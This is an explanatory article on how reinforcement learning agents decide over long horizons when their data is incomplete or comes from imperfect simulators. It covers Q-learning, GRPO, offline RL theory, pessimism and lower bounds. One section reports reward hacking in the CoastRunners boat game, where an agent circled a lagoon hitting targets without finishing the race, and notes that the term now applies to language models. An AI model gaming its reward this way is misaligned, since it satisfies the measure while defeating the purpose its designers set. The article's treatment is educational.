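# How reinforcement learning agents make long-term decisions when their training data is missing or unrealistic

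## How agents learn by trial and error, and how their data can fall short

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts to choose high-scoring actions more often, without being given the right answers. Engineers use the method to train programs that play video games and control robots, and AI companies use it to train language models that write code and operate software. All these systems depend on experience, which may not include the situation at hand or may come from a simulator that behaves differently from the world. Either fault can do more damage in a long task, where an early choice determines which situations come later.

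### The learning loop

In a delivery robot that carries parcels from a depot to customers' houses, the control program is the agent. Its environment is everything it cannot change at will, including the streets, the weather and the robot's battery. The state is the situation at a given moment, such as which junction the robot is at and how much charge it has left. At each junction the agent chooses an action, such as turning left or waiting, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. For example, the designers might subtract one point for every minute on the road and add 20 points when the customer takes the parcel. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and can be a lookup table or a large neural network.

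One trip from depot to door is an episode, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward that arrives k decisions from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the 20 points for a delivery ten decisions away count for about 7 points now, and for a delivery a hundred decisions away they count for practically nothing. With γ at 0.99, the delivery a hundred decisions away counts for about 7 points. A designer who wants long-term decisions therefore has to set γ close to 1, but every estimate then depends on a much longer stretch of future events.

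A Q-value is an agent's estimate of the return it can expect from taking a given action in a given state and following its policy afterwards. The simplest agents keep a table with one Q-value for each pair of state and action. They usually choose the action with the highest Q-value in the current state, but occasionally choose at random to learn about actions they would otherwise never take.

### One update, with numbers

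Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins devised in 1989, is a rule for correcting that table after every step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward that followed and s′ the next state. The max is the highest Q-value available in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, and the learning rate η sets how far the old estimate moves toward it.

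Suppose the robot's table holds 12 for leaving the depot by the canal path and 10 for leaving by the main road, so the robot takes the canal path. Four minutes later it reaches a footbridge with steps it cannot climb, and the reward for that stretch is −4. Its best option there is to wait for the lift beside the bridge, which has a value of 5 in the table. With γ at 0.9, the target is −4 + 0.9 × 5 = 0.5. The old estimate of 12 is 11.5 above the target, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the agent lowers the estimate by half that difference, to 6.25. The main road now has the higher value, at 10, so the robot will take it on the next trip unless it chooses at random.

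For this agent, learning from a mistake means little more than lowering one entry in a table. The agent doesn't record why the trip went badly, and a similar footbridge across town keeps its old value. The robot also made the update before finishing the trip, using 5 as an estimate for the rest of the journey. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. It makes learning quick, but if the 5 is wrong, part of the error carries over into the 6.25.

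Bootstrapping can make learning slow in long tasks. Murphy gives an example with three positions in a row, where the only reward is one point for stepping off one end. All entries start at zero, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 1. After the first episode, only the position next to the exit has a useful entry, 1. After the second, the middle position has 0.9, and after the third, the far position has 0.81. The effect of the reward moves back one decision per episode. Updates that span several steps speed this up, but in a task with a thousand decisions, the evidence about the first choice still has to pass back through many updates to reach it.

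When Q-learning stores its values in a table, it eventually finds the best policy if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. No real robot can meet the condition on visits. Q-learning can also use experience from any source, including another system's logs, which makes stored data attractive for training, but stored data doesn't meet that condition either.

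Taking the max over noisy value estimates also causes errors, because the highest estimate is likely to be too high. In another of Murphy's examples, the agent can leave at once for a reward of 0 or enter a second state with many actions, whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. A few of those actions give high rewards at first by luck, and the max selects them, so the agent comes to favour entering the second state even though that choice loses on average. If the agent keeps trying an overrated action, it will sooner or later receive a poor reward and lower its estimate. If it cannot try actions, nothing corrects extrapolation error, which is the error in a value estimate for a state and action missing from the data.

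Most problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network computes the Q-values instead. A table leaves untried entries at their starting values, where an engineer can see them, but a network produces a value for every state and action, tried or not. Training can also fail when the data has no gaps. In a small example by the computer scientist Leemon Baird, which Murphy reproduces, every reward and every true value is zero, yet the parameters of a linear approximation, far simpler than a modern network, grow without limit. This happens because the example combines approximate values, bootstrapping, and data from a different policy than the one being evaluated.

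### Training language-model agents on whole attempts

Developers of language-model agents often use policy-gradient methods, which skip the table and adjust the policy directly, making the choices in good attempts more probable. The model writes text in small pieces called tokens. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. One such method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task and a checker gives each attempt a reward. The algorithm then computes what *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives as

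advantage of attempt i = (reward of attempt i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model tries four times to repair a program and one attempt passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the passing attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each failed attempt −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the passing attempt more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once.

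Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes this also happening in tool-using agents that search for information before they answer. A pointless detour in a successful attempt therefore gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem, and one blunder after forty sensible steps counts against all forty. Averaging over many attempts corrects some of these errors. Other versions reward individual steps, as *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) points out, so the advantage can vary within an attempt.

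A method can score whole attempts and still use value estimates. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which GRPO is derived from, trains a second network called a critic to estimate how well the model will do from a given point. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the critic is often as large as the model, and GRPO saves that memory by comparing attempts with each other. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats GRPO as PPO with a different advantage function, which seems right.

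Because GRPO compares attempts within a group, the least bad attempt receives a positive advantage even when all of them are poor. If all four attempts fail with a reward of 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task, however often it comes up. GRPO also needs an environment where the model can make its attempts, such as a test suite or a mock website. Untried actions are therefore less of a concern than they are when training on old logs, but it matters more whether the practice environment resembles the real one.

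### Missing data

The clearest case of missing data is offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from previously collected data without collecting more (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). It is attractive when experiments would be expensive, dangerous or unethical. Suppose the delivery company has two years of logs from human couriers and wants to use them to train the robot. The couriers' habits are then the behavior policy, meaning the policy that produced every decision in the data.

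Some states will be missing from the logs. If no courier ever delivered to the industrial estate, the logs have no data about its streets. A missing action is easier to overlook, because there can be plenty of data about the state where it was available. If couriers passed the entrance to the canal path ten thousand times but never turned into it, the logs have detailed data about that junction but no evidence about the path.

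Missing context is worse, because it can make the existing data misleading. For example, couriers might take the canal path only when they can see it is free of ice, while the logs don't record ice. Every recorded trip along the path would then go well. An agent that learns from those trips will rate the path highly and send the robot down it even when it is icy. More logs of the same kind would make the agent's estimate more precise without correcting it.

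Rewards can be missing too. The company may know every route its couriers took but have delivery outcomes only for customers who complained, or it may never have recorded whether parcels arrived intact. The agent can still learn to predict where a route leads, but it has no basis for judging whether the result was good.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the offline problem fundamentally harder than ordinary supervised learning, where a program learns to reproduce known answers. A program that only imitates the couriers can be trained on some days of their logs and tested on others, and the two sets of days will be similar. A policy meant to outperform the couriers has to act differently from them, and each different action can lead to a state with fewer records, leaving less evidence for the next choice. For the same reason, a dataset's size is a poor guide to its coverage,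 which is how fully it includes the states and actions that a candidate policy would visit. For example, a million trips along the main road give very good coverage for a policy that uses that road but none for a policy that uses the canal.

### Unrealistic data and the sim-to-real gap

An agent can try anything in a simulator, so it no longer lacks data, but some of the results may differ from what would happen in the real world. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible differences by the part of the decision problem they affect. It argues that this scheme, which roboticists already use, also fits language-model agents. The table applies the scheme to both robots and language-model agents.

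| What differs | Delivery robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The simulated camera sees every obstacle; the real one has glare, rain and blocked views | Practice requests are tidy English; real users make typos and write in other languages |
| Actions | Simulated wheels turn at once and by the exact amount; real motors lag and slip | Practice tools are few and distinct; real systems offer overlapping tools with similar names |
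| Transitions | Simulated kerbs and wet leaves follow a simplified formula | Practice tools always work; real ones time out or return half an answer |
| Rewards | The simulator scores arrival and ignores scratched cars | The simulator scores the right answer and ignores fees and delays |

Even a small difference in how actions turn out can change which policy is best. In a textbook exercise, an agent walks along a cliff, losing 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. Q-learning gives the highest value to the path along the edge, because the max in its update assumes that every later step will be the best available. While the agent still takes a random step one time in ten, it sometimes falls, and it scores worse than an agent that learned to keep its distance because its update accounts for the random steps. An agent trained in a simulator with perfect motors is likewise more likely to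 leave little margin for error.

In their research agenda, Liu and colleagues argue for most of their parallels without measurements. For observations, they cite error rates from an earlier study of models filling in the inputs to software tools. GPT-5, a 2025 model, made errors in 13.5% of cases when the request was in English and 28.5% when it was in Chinese; for Qwen3-Next-80B, the rates were 5.5% and 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but then copied a Chinese value into a field that accepted only English. All five models in the comparison made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, so unfamiliarity with a language cannot fully explain the errors.

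The sim-to-real gap puts a single number on the combined effect of such differences:

sim-to-real gap of a policy = its performance in simulation − its performance in reality

Performance in the simulator and in the real world must be measured the same way. If the robot delivers 95% of parcels on time in the simulator and 70% in town, its gap is 25 percentage points. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) likewise defines the gap for a particular policy, so a policy that avoids the canal may have almost no gap even if the simulator models the canal badly. A small gap doesn't show that a policy is good, since a robot that never leaves the depot performs equally badly in both places. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) uses "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments and "performance gap" for the absolute difference in a policy's results, and it notes that transfer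 can succeed without an exact copy of the world. Gaps can still be enormous. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports an agent that scored 1,061% above human level in simulation and 99% below it on the real system.

### A reward that missed its purpose

Even in a realistic environment, an agent can learn the wrong behavior if the reward measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass so that it hit them as they reappeared.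 Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The agent trained in the same game it was meant to play, so an inaccurate simulator did not cause its failure. Measured by game score, it had no significant sim-to-real gap. The failure appears only if someone measures whether the boat finishes. DeepMind (2020) explained the case as a fault in reward shaping, the practice of giving extra rewards on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each position has a fixed score and the agent receives the change in score as it moves. Leaving discounting aside, the rewards for a loop back to the starting point then add up to zero. The targets in the lagoon instead gave more points on every lap. Researchers now call this behavior reward hacking, and they use the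 same term for language models.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof can establish that no method could rank the canal path from logs in which nobody took it, but only under assumptions that someone must still check against the town. Controlled experiments can change one thing, such as the share of trips missing from the data, and attribute the difference in results to that change. However, the experimenters chose the environment, often a game or a simulator, and a different one might have given a different answer. Retrospective studies of hospital records involve real patients, but researchers cannot observe what would have happened under the treatment a learned policy recommends. They have to estimate it from doctors' past decisions, which may have depended on things nobody wrote down. Of these kinds of evidence, only an incident report shows that a failure occurred in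 a system people were running. But it rarely gives the number of similar runs that went well, and the company that built the agent often wrote it, so it is poor evidence of how common the failure is.

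## Proofs about learning from an incomplete record

The simplest proof about missing data compares two imaginary towns. In one, the canal path saves the delivery robot ten minutes, and in the other it ends at a locked gate. No courier in either town ever took the path, and everything else is the same, so the two towns produce identical logs. An algorithm therefore produces the same policy for both towns, however large its network or however much computing power it has, and that policy must be wrong in one of them.

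An algorithm does, however, determine what value goes where the record is blank. Ordinary Q-learning handles those blanks badly.

### Choosing among actions nobody tried

Suppose an agent faces a single decision with ten actions. The log has plenty of data on one action, which is worth 1, and the agent estimates its value correctly. The other nine are worth 0 and never appear in the log, but a neural network still estimates a value for each. Assume each of these nine estimates is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

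The estimate for any one unrecorded action stays below 1 with probability 0.841. All nine stay below 1 with probability 0.841⁹, or about 0.21. In the other 79% of cases, at least one estimate exceeds 1, and the agent takes the worthless action whose estimate is highest. Its average reward is about 0.21, when it could have been 1.

The nine true values are all 0, but the highest of the nine estimates averages about 1.5. The agent would go wrong 16% of the time with one unrecorded action, and practically always with 99.

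Sparse data has the same effect as absent data. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) consider rewards with standard normal noise, where an average over n records has variance 1/n. One record for each of the nine bad actions gives the same noise as in the example, while four records each would cut the failure rate to about 19%. Jin, Yang and Wang call the cause of these failures a spurious correlation. The lucky reward that made an estimate too high also made the agent choose that action, so the errors no longer average out.

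This can happen even when the log is full of good decisions. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove that for every log size from 500 records upward, there is a problem in which the policy that generated the log chooses the best action at least 91% of the time, yet an agent that picks the action with the highest average reward loses almost 0.3 in expectation, on a reward scale of 0 to 1. In their illustration, the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, while inferior actions give 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. An inferior action that appears in the log once, and happens to give 1, has an average of 1, higher than the best action's.

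### The problem that Q-learning solves instead

In a task with many decisions, an unrecorded action can mislead the agent long before the agent has the chance to take it. Each Q-learning update uses the reward and next state from the log, but takes the maximum value over every action available in that state, including those missing from the log. When the robot learns from a recorded trip from the depot to the canal junction, it also looks up the value of the unrecorded canal path. If that value is the highest at the junction, the robot uses it to update the estimate for the depot.

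*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019), which introduced the term "extrapolation error" for this, proves that Q-learning on a fixed batch of data, with its values stored in a table, converges to the optimal values of a different decision problem. In that problem, each recorded action leads to each next state as often as it did in the batch. Each unrecorded action ends the episode immediately, with a reward equal to the initial value the programmer gave its table entry. If the entry for the canal path began at 12, the agent acts as if the path were worth 12 points, and further training on the same batch does not correct this.

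Setting every entry to zero therefore affects which actions the agent prefers. In a game where all rewards are positive, unrecorded actions look worthless, so the agent avoids them. The delivery robot, however, loses a point for every minute on the road. Without discounting, a 30-minute trip that ends in a 20-point delivery has a return of −10, so an unrecorded action valued at 0 looks better than making the delivery.

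Even if nothing is missing, the substitute problem can differ from the real one. If the lift beside the footbridge works nine times in ten but was broken on one of two recorded visits, the agent learns that it fails half the time. Neural networks add another source of error, because training gives the most weight to the most frequent records. A network can fit the main road closely but be inaccurate in places the couriers seldom went, and the new policy may go to those places.

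Methods that generalize between states do not leave an unrecorded action at its initial value. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states, A and B. Action 1 in state A earns a point and moves the agent to B, and action 0 in state B brings it back. The data contains only these two moves, which are optimal. The learning method is an older one that averages over similar recorded states. It estimates an action's value from recorded uses of the same action in other states, so action 1 gets the same value in both. With γ at 0.9, that value is 5.26, against 4.74 for action 0. The agent therefore chooses action 1 everywhere, so it earns one point and never returns from B. With deep networks, the estimates can also grow without settling, as Fujimoto and colleagues observed in a simulated hopping robot.

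### How the error reaches earlier decisions

The size of the error at each decision follows from a short derivation. Let Q be the true value of following a policy π, and Q_B the value computed from the batch. Each is an average of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′) [ r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

Q_B(s, a) = Σ p_B(s′) [ r + γ Q_B(s′, π(s′)) ]

The sums run over possible next states. Here p(s′) is the true probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s, and p_B(s′) is its frequency in the batch. Define the error ε as Q − Q_B, so that an overestimate gives a negative error. Replacing the next-state Q in the upper equation with Q_B + ε, and then subtracting the lower equation, gives

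ε(s, a) = Σ [ p(s′) − p_B(s′) ] [ r + γ Q_B(s′, π(s′)) ] + γ Σ p(s′) ε(s′, π(s′))

The part before the plus sign is new error, caused by the batch having the wrong odds for this action. The rest is error carried over from the next decision, reduced by the discount factor.

Suppose the canal path is really worth 2 but its entry still holds the initial 12, so its error is −10. The couriers walked to the canal junction thousands of times and always arrived, so this stretch adds no new error, but the canal path's error still carries back to it as 0.9 × −10 = −9. Ten decisions before the junction, the error is −3.5 with γ at 0.9 and −9 with γ at 0.99. The depot's values can therefore be badly wrong because of a gap ten junctions away, even if the log covers the depot perfectly. Raising γ to make the agent plan further ahead also carries more of the error back to earlier decisions.

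In a table, errors from successive steps add up. If every decision adds one point of error in the same direction, the total approaches 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 points when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The recursion describes a fixed policy. An agent that keeps improving its policy does worse than this suggests, because it keeps moving toward choices whose values are too high in the table.

The recursion also shows how to avoid the error. The computed value of a policy is exact if the batch has the right odds for every state and action the policy visits. In a deterministic world, one record of each is enough. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore restrict the max to actions that appear in the data for that state. They prove that in a deterministic world, with logs of complete trips, this rule finds the best policy that stays within the record, and that this policy does at least as well as the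 couriers from any recorded state. The policy can join the start of one courier's route to the end of another's. The result is weaker when outcomes are random, because matching the odds exactly may take infinitely many records.

### Measuring coverage

Whether an action appears in a log at all is a crude measure. Theorists use the concentrability coefficient, which compares how often a target policy and the recorded data visit each state and action:

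C = the largest value, over all states and actions, of (target policy's share of visits) / (share of the records)

If the target policy takes the canal path in 20% of its decisions and the path makes up 0.2% of the records, the ratio for that path is 100. If the path never appears in the records, the ratio is infinite. The coefficient is 1 when the target policy produced the data.

The ratio can multiply over a series of decisions. Suppose the best route requires five correct turns in a row, and the couriers make each correct turn 10% of the time. A wrong turn leads to another part of town. The couriers complete the sequence on 0.1⁵ of their trips, or one in 100,000, while the target policy completes it every time. The coefficient is 100,000, and a log of a million trips contains about ten examples of the last correct turn. With ten turns, the coefficient would be ten billion.

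This happens only because wrong turns take the couriers off the route. If every side street led back to the same next junction, the couriers would reach all five junctions on every trip, and the ratio would be 10 at each. So the horizon alone doesn't determine coverage, and a long task in which mistakes are easy to undo can have better coverage than a short one in which they aren't.

Importance sampling is one method that doesn't benefit from streets that rejoin. It estimates a new policy's return by giving more weight to recorded trips that the new policy would have been more likely to make than the policy that produced the data. A trip's weight is the product of one factor for each decision, so it can reach 100,000 after five turns in either town. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, note that the variance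 of such estimates grows exponentially with the horizon when the two policies differ significantly.

Guarantees also differ in which policies the log has to cover. Many earlier ones needed a finite coefficient for every possible policy, so the couriers would have had to try everything, including clearly dangerous driving. Rashidinejad and colleagues need a finite coefficient only for the best policy, or for whichever policy the agent has to match. A company's logs are far more likely to meet that condition.

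### The pessimism guarantee

To get by with this narrower coverage, an algorithm has to stop rewarding ignorance. The pessimistic approach subtracts a penalty from each estimate, and the penalty is larger when there is less data. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues choose the recorded action with the highest

average recorded reward − √( ln(2A/δ) / 2n )

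where A is the number of actions, n is the number of records of this one, and δ sets how cautious the penalty is. With ten actions and δ at 0.05, the penalty is 1.73 for an action with one record and 0.05 for an action with a thousand. An action that paid 1 on its only appearance scores −0.73. An action that averaged 0.5 over a thousand appearances scores 0.45, so the agent takes that one.

The core of the proof is short. Suppose every average is within its penalty of the truth, which is very likely by design. Then

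true value of the chosen action ≥ its penalized score ≥ the best action's penalized score ≥ the best action's true value − 2 × the best action's penalty

The chosen action's true value is at least its score, because the penalty covers any overestimate. Its score is at least as high as the best action's, or the agent would have chosen the best action. The best action's score can fall below its true value by at most twice its penalty, because its average may be too low by up to one penalty and the agent then subtracts another. The agent therefore loses at most twice the best action's penalty, which depends only on how much data there is about that action, even though the agent doesn't know which action it is.

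Jin and colleagues extend the argument to many decisions. Their algorithm starts with the last decision and works backward. At each step it estimates every action's value, subtracts a penalty, keeps the result between zero and the most the agent could still earn, and passes the highest value to the step before. A route that leads into unrecorded streets therefore looks poor from the depot onward. If the penalties are valid,

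loss relative to the best policy ≤ 2 × the expected sum of penalties along the best policy's route

In a small deterministic world, each penalty shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of records of the best action at that step, so four times as many records halve the bound. The agent can outperform the couriers even if most of them took bad routes, as long as enough of them covered each part of the best route.

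The guarantee requires that the data come from the same decision problem the agent will face, and that rewards and next states depend only on the recorded state and action. The couriers may choose any actions, even deliberately bad ones. The second condition fails in the earlier example of the unrecorded ice. More records shrink the penalty there but not the error, so the agent ends up confident in wrong estimates.

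The other condition is that the penalties exceed the errors for all states, actions and steps at once. Jin and colleagues prove this for problems in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features, but their paper has no comparable proof for deep networks. Using disagreement among several networks to measure uncertainty is a plausible substitute, but it may not work. When Fujimoto and colleagues tried it, it failed to keep a simulated robot to the recorded expert's actions.

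Jin and colleagues correctly describe their result as free of assumptions about coverage. But where the log lacks the best route, the penalties are so large that the bound can exceed the worst possible loss, in which case it is true but useless to an engineer. The algorithm can still compete with policies that the log does cover, as Rashidinejad and colleagues show explicitly for single decisions.

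Even with good coverage, long tasks need much more data. Jin and colleagues' bound on the loss grows with H²/√K, where H is the horizon and K is the number of recorded trips, so doubling the horizon requires 16 times as many trips to keep the same bound. In Rashidinejad and colleagues' discounted version, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the records needed for their guarantee by 100,000. They also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs at least about a thousandfold increase.

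Crude penalties cause part of this loss. A penalty proportional to H/√n is set as if every action's consequences could range over the whole possible return. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes penalties based on how much the consequences vary in the data. These penalties are much smaller for a road that always takes about the same time. When the log covers everything, the best achievable loss scales as H^1.5/√n, so keeping the loss the same when the horizon doubles takes eight times as much data.

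Pessimism isn't always the best method, either. When there is only one decision to make and the couriers choose the best action more than half the time, an agent can copy their most common choice. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that its expected loss then falls exponentially with the amount of data, much faster than under pessimism. If the best action accounts for less than half the records, copying can fail completely. No single setting of the researchers' penalty achieves the best possible rate in both situations, and an engineer may not know which one the log represents.

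### Perfect features and an exponential need for data

An agent can describe states with features such as distance, slope and traffic instead of keeping a table. In ordinary prediction, features can fill gaps in the data. If house prices depend linearly on size and age, a modest sample that varies in both is enough to price a house unlike any in the sample. Wang and colleagues prove that values in reinforcement learning don't work the same way.

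The assumptions favor the algorithm. The value of every policy is an exact weighted sum of d features, the data covers all d feature directions as evenly as possible, and the algorithm only has to estimate the value of a policy it is given. Even so, in the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as (d/2)^H, where H is the number of decisions. With 20 features and ten decisions, that is on the order of ten billion samples. Ordinary regression is enough when there is only one decision.

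The proof constructs a problem with d/2 ordinary states and one special state at each step. The data contains only the ordinary states. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features divided by √(d/2). For the action that leads to the next special state, this makes the special state's value √(d/2) times the ordinary states' value. The policy being evaluated starts in a special state and visits only special states. All recorded rewards are zero until the last step, where they are +1 or −1.

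The policy is worth 0 in one version of this problem, where +1 and −1 are equally likely, and 1 in the other, where +1 is slightly more likely. With 20 features and ten decisions, the chance of +1 is 50% in the first version and 50.0005% in the second, and nothing else in the data differs. As with the two towns, the logs are almost the same, so telling the versions apart takes billions of records.

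At each step, an algorithm that uses regression estimates the ordinary states' values with some error, then extrapolates to the special state, which multiplies the error by √10, or about 3.2. As the algorithm works backward over ten steps, the error grows by a factor of 100,000. With a million records, the error is about 0.001 at the last step and about 100 at the first, where the true value is either 0 or 1. If the values are stored in a table instead, an error inherited from a later step never grows as it moves backward.

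The result applies to choosing a policy as well as evaluating one. Wang and colleagues add a first step where the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering the hard problem. To choose well, the agent has to find out whether the hard problem is worth 0 or 1.

The data covers every feature direction but contains no special state, so the policy's concentrability coefficient is infinite. One could therefore object that the coverage was poor, and that a log with a small coefficient might have been enough.

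### Good coverage and a correct function class

Dylan Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) answered that open question in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. Their construction has two actions, and the coefficient is at most 16 for every policy. The learner receives two candidate value functions, and for every policy, the correct value function is one of the two. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples at least proportional to the cube root of the number of states. With fewer, it loses a fixed fraction of the maximum return on some version of the problem.

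The number of states can be arbitrarily large. If each camera image is a state, even the cube root of the number of states is larger than any dataset. The result also holds with a horizon of three, so the problem is hard even without a long chain of decisions.

Even with a large log, a learner can't test two candidates against the data as it could in supervised learning, where each record includes the right answer. A courier's log contains the immediate reward and the next state, but not the return that a new policy would have earned from there, so the learner has to estimate it. When there are far more states than records, most states appear at most once, and the learner can't work out the transition probabilities by counting.

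Foster and colleagues construct a problem in which this difficulty is decisive because of what they call over-coverage, where the data includes states that no policy can reach. These seemingly harmless extra records create a misleading statistical link between the unreachable and reachable states, which prevents the learner from identifying how the reachable states behave. The courier logs could similarly include the top of the footbridge, which human couriers can reach by climbing the steps but the robot cannot reach under any policy.

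Logs that come entirely from policies the agent could follow itself cannot contain unreachable states. Foster and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker result for such logs. The number of samples must still grow either with a power of the number of states or exponentially with the coefficient or the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The difficulty in this case comes from states that the agent could reach but rarely would, and that make up a large share of the data.

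### Assumptions that make learning possible again

Learning becomes feasible when the assumptions about the data or the value functions are stronger. The table compares four combinations.

| What the log covers | What the value functions can represent | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature direction, but not every state | The value of every policy | Exponential in the horizon in the worst case (Wang and colleagues) |
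| Every reachable state and action | The value of every policy | Grows with the number of states in the worst case (Foster and colleagues) |
| Every reachable state and action | The best policy's value, plus Bellman completeness | Polynomial, whatever the number of states |
| The best policy's route | Everything needed in a linear problem with known features | Polynomial, using pessimism (Jin and colleagues) |

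A class of candidate value functions is Bellman complete if updating any function in the class gives another function in the class. The update of a function f assigns to each state and action the expected value of r + γ max f(s′, a′). Q-learning with a network repeatedly fits such updates. If the class is complete, it contains the correct target for every fit, and ordinary regression can find it. Otherwise, even the best fit in the class may be inaccurate, and the next update is computed from that inaccurate function.

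Completeness is a stricter assumption than it looks. Adding even one function to a class can break completeness, although it can't remove the right answer from a class that already contains it. Completeness fails if the update of the new function lies outside the class, so a larger network isn't automatically safer. The linear problems that Jin and colleagues study are complete by construction, because updating any function gives a linear function of the features. Their guarantee is therefore compatible with the exponential lower bound, which assumes only that the values are linear.

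Another remedy is data that closely resembles what the new policy will encounter. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound that contains the product of one mismatch factor for each step. A factor of 1 means the data fully covers the policy's next choices. With a factor of 1.1 at every step, the product is 2.6 after ten decisions and nearly 14,000 after a hundred. The bound is therefore useful for a long task only if the policy stays very close to the recorded behavior.

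Foster and colleagues point out that good data coverage and a function class that contains every policy's value function are enough for learning if the agent can start new trials from the states in the data. Their negative result depends on the agent having only the logged data.

### Worst cases and practical tasks

A lower bound of this kind proves that at least one hard problem exists, but it does not show how common such problems are, and neither paper tests this. Foster and colleagues suggest only that data produced by actual policies is perhaps more natural in practice.

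The exponential construction looks contrived, because every recorded state gives an almost undetectable signal about the reward, while the states that matter most have easily detected rewards and never appear in the log. Few companies would have a log like that. But the problem is otherwise small, with two actions and a number of states that grows only in proportion to d times H, and Wang and colleagues note that the features need not have exactly the form they chose. The construction also relies on two ordinary facts, that new policies visit unrecorded states and that networks extrapolate to them.

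Fujimoto and colleagues found that a standard algorithm learned two easy toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from 5,000 steps of random actions. Random actions cover most of the situations in such small environments, so this result is little evidence that the algorithm would succeed in one as large as a town.

An engineer can only partly determine from the log which of these cases a particular task resembles. The log shows how often each action occurs in each recorded state. But the engineer can't calculate the best policy's concentrability coefficient without knowing which states that policy visits and which actions it takes there, which is what the agent is supposed to learn.

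## Proofs about acting in situations never met in training

An agent that practises in a simulator can avoid the gaps in the couriers' logs, but it will still meet places that the simulator did not include. A delivery robot might practise in 200 simulated towns until it makes no mistakes in any of them, yet still behave badly in a new town of the same kind. The policy that works best in the training towns is not necessarily the best choice for a robot that has seen only those towns and must now work in another.

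### The zookeeper's map

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in each zoo it visits. The robot can peek through enclosure windows until it sees otters, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that unambiguously marks the otter enclosure. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so using the map earns more reward than peeking, and reinforcement learning teaches the robot to use the map.

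A new zoo has a new map. If the robot reads 80% of new maps correctly, it finds the otters in 80% of new zoos, whereas it would find them in 95% if it peeked. More training in the same zoos cannot teach it to peek, because peeking is the worse choice in all of them. An engineer could measure the 80% by keeping some zoos out of training, but the robot's reward comes only from the training zoos.

With enough training zoos, map reading would succeed more than 95% of the time and become the right choice. The best strategy for a new zoo therefore depends on how many zoos the robot has already seen, even though the zoos themselves are the same. Each map shows exactly where the otters are, but several ways of reading maps fit all the training examples, and the robot cannot tell which is correct. The otters' location is thus partly hidden from the robot.

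### Not knowing which world it is

The kind of decision problem described so far is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. In an MDP, the agent sees the full state, which includes everything that affects what happens next. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent sees only part of the state. Ghosh and colleagues prove that limited training turns an MDP into a POMDP. They call it the epistemic POMDP because the hidden part is something the agent doesn't know about the world.

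The construction starts with a probability for every world the agent might face. The training data rules out some worlds and changes the probabilities of the rest. Each test episode then draws one world at random from those that remain and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The agent sees its situation within that world but not which world it is. A policy's score in this game equals its expected return at test time:

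expected test return = Σ (probability of the world, given the training data) × (the policy's return in that world)

The equation follows directly from the definitions if the starting probabilities are right. Nobody knows these probabilities for real towns, so an engineer can't use the equation to calculate how well a robot will do. It is useful for showing what good policies look like, including some that seem odd.

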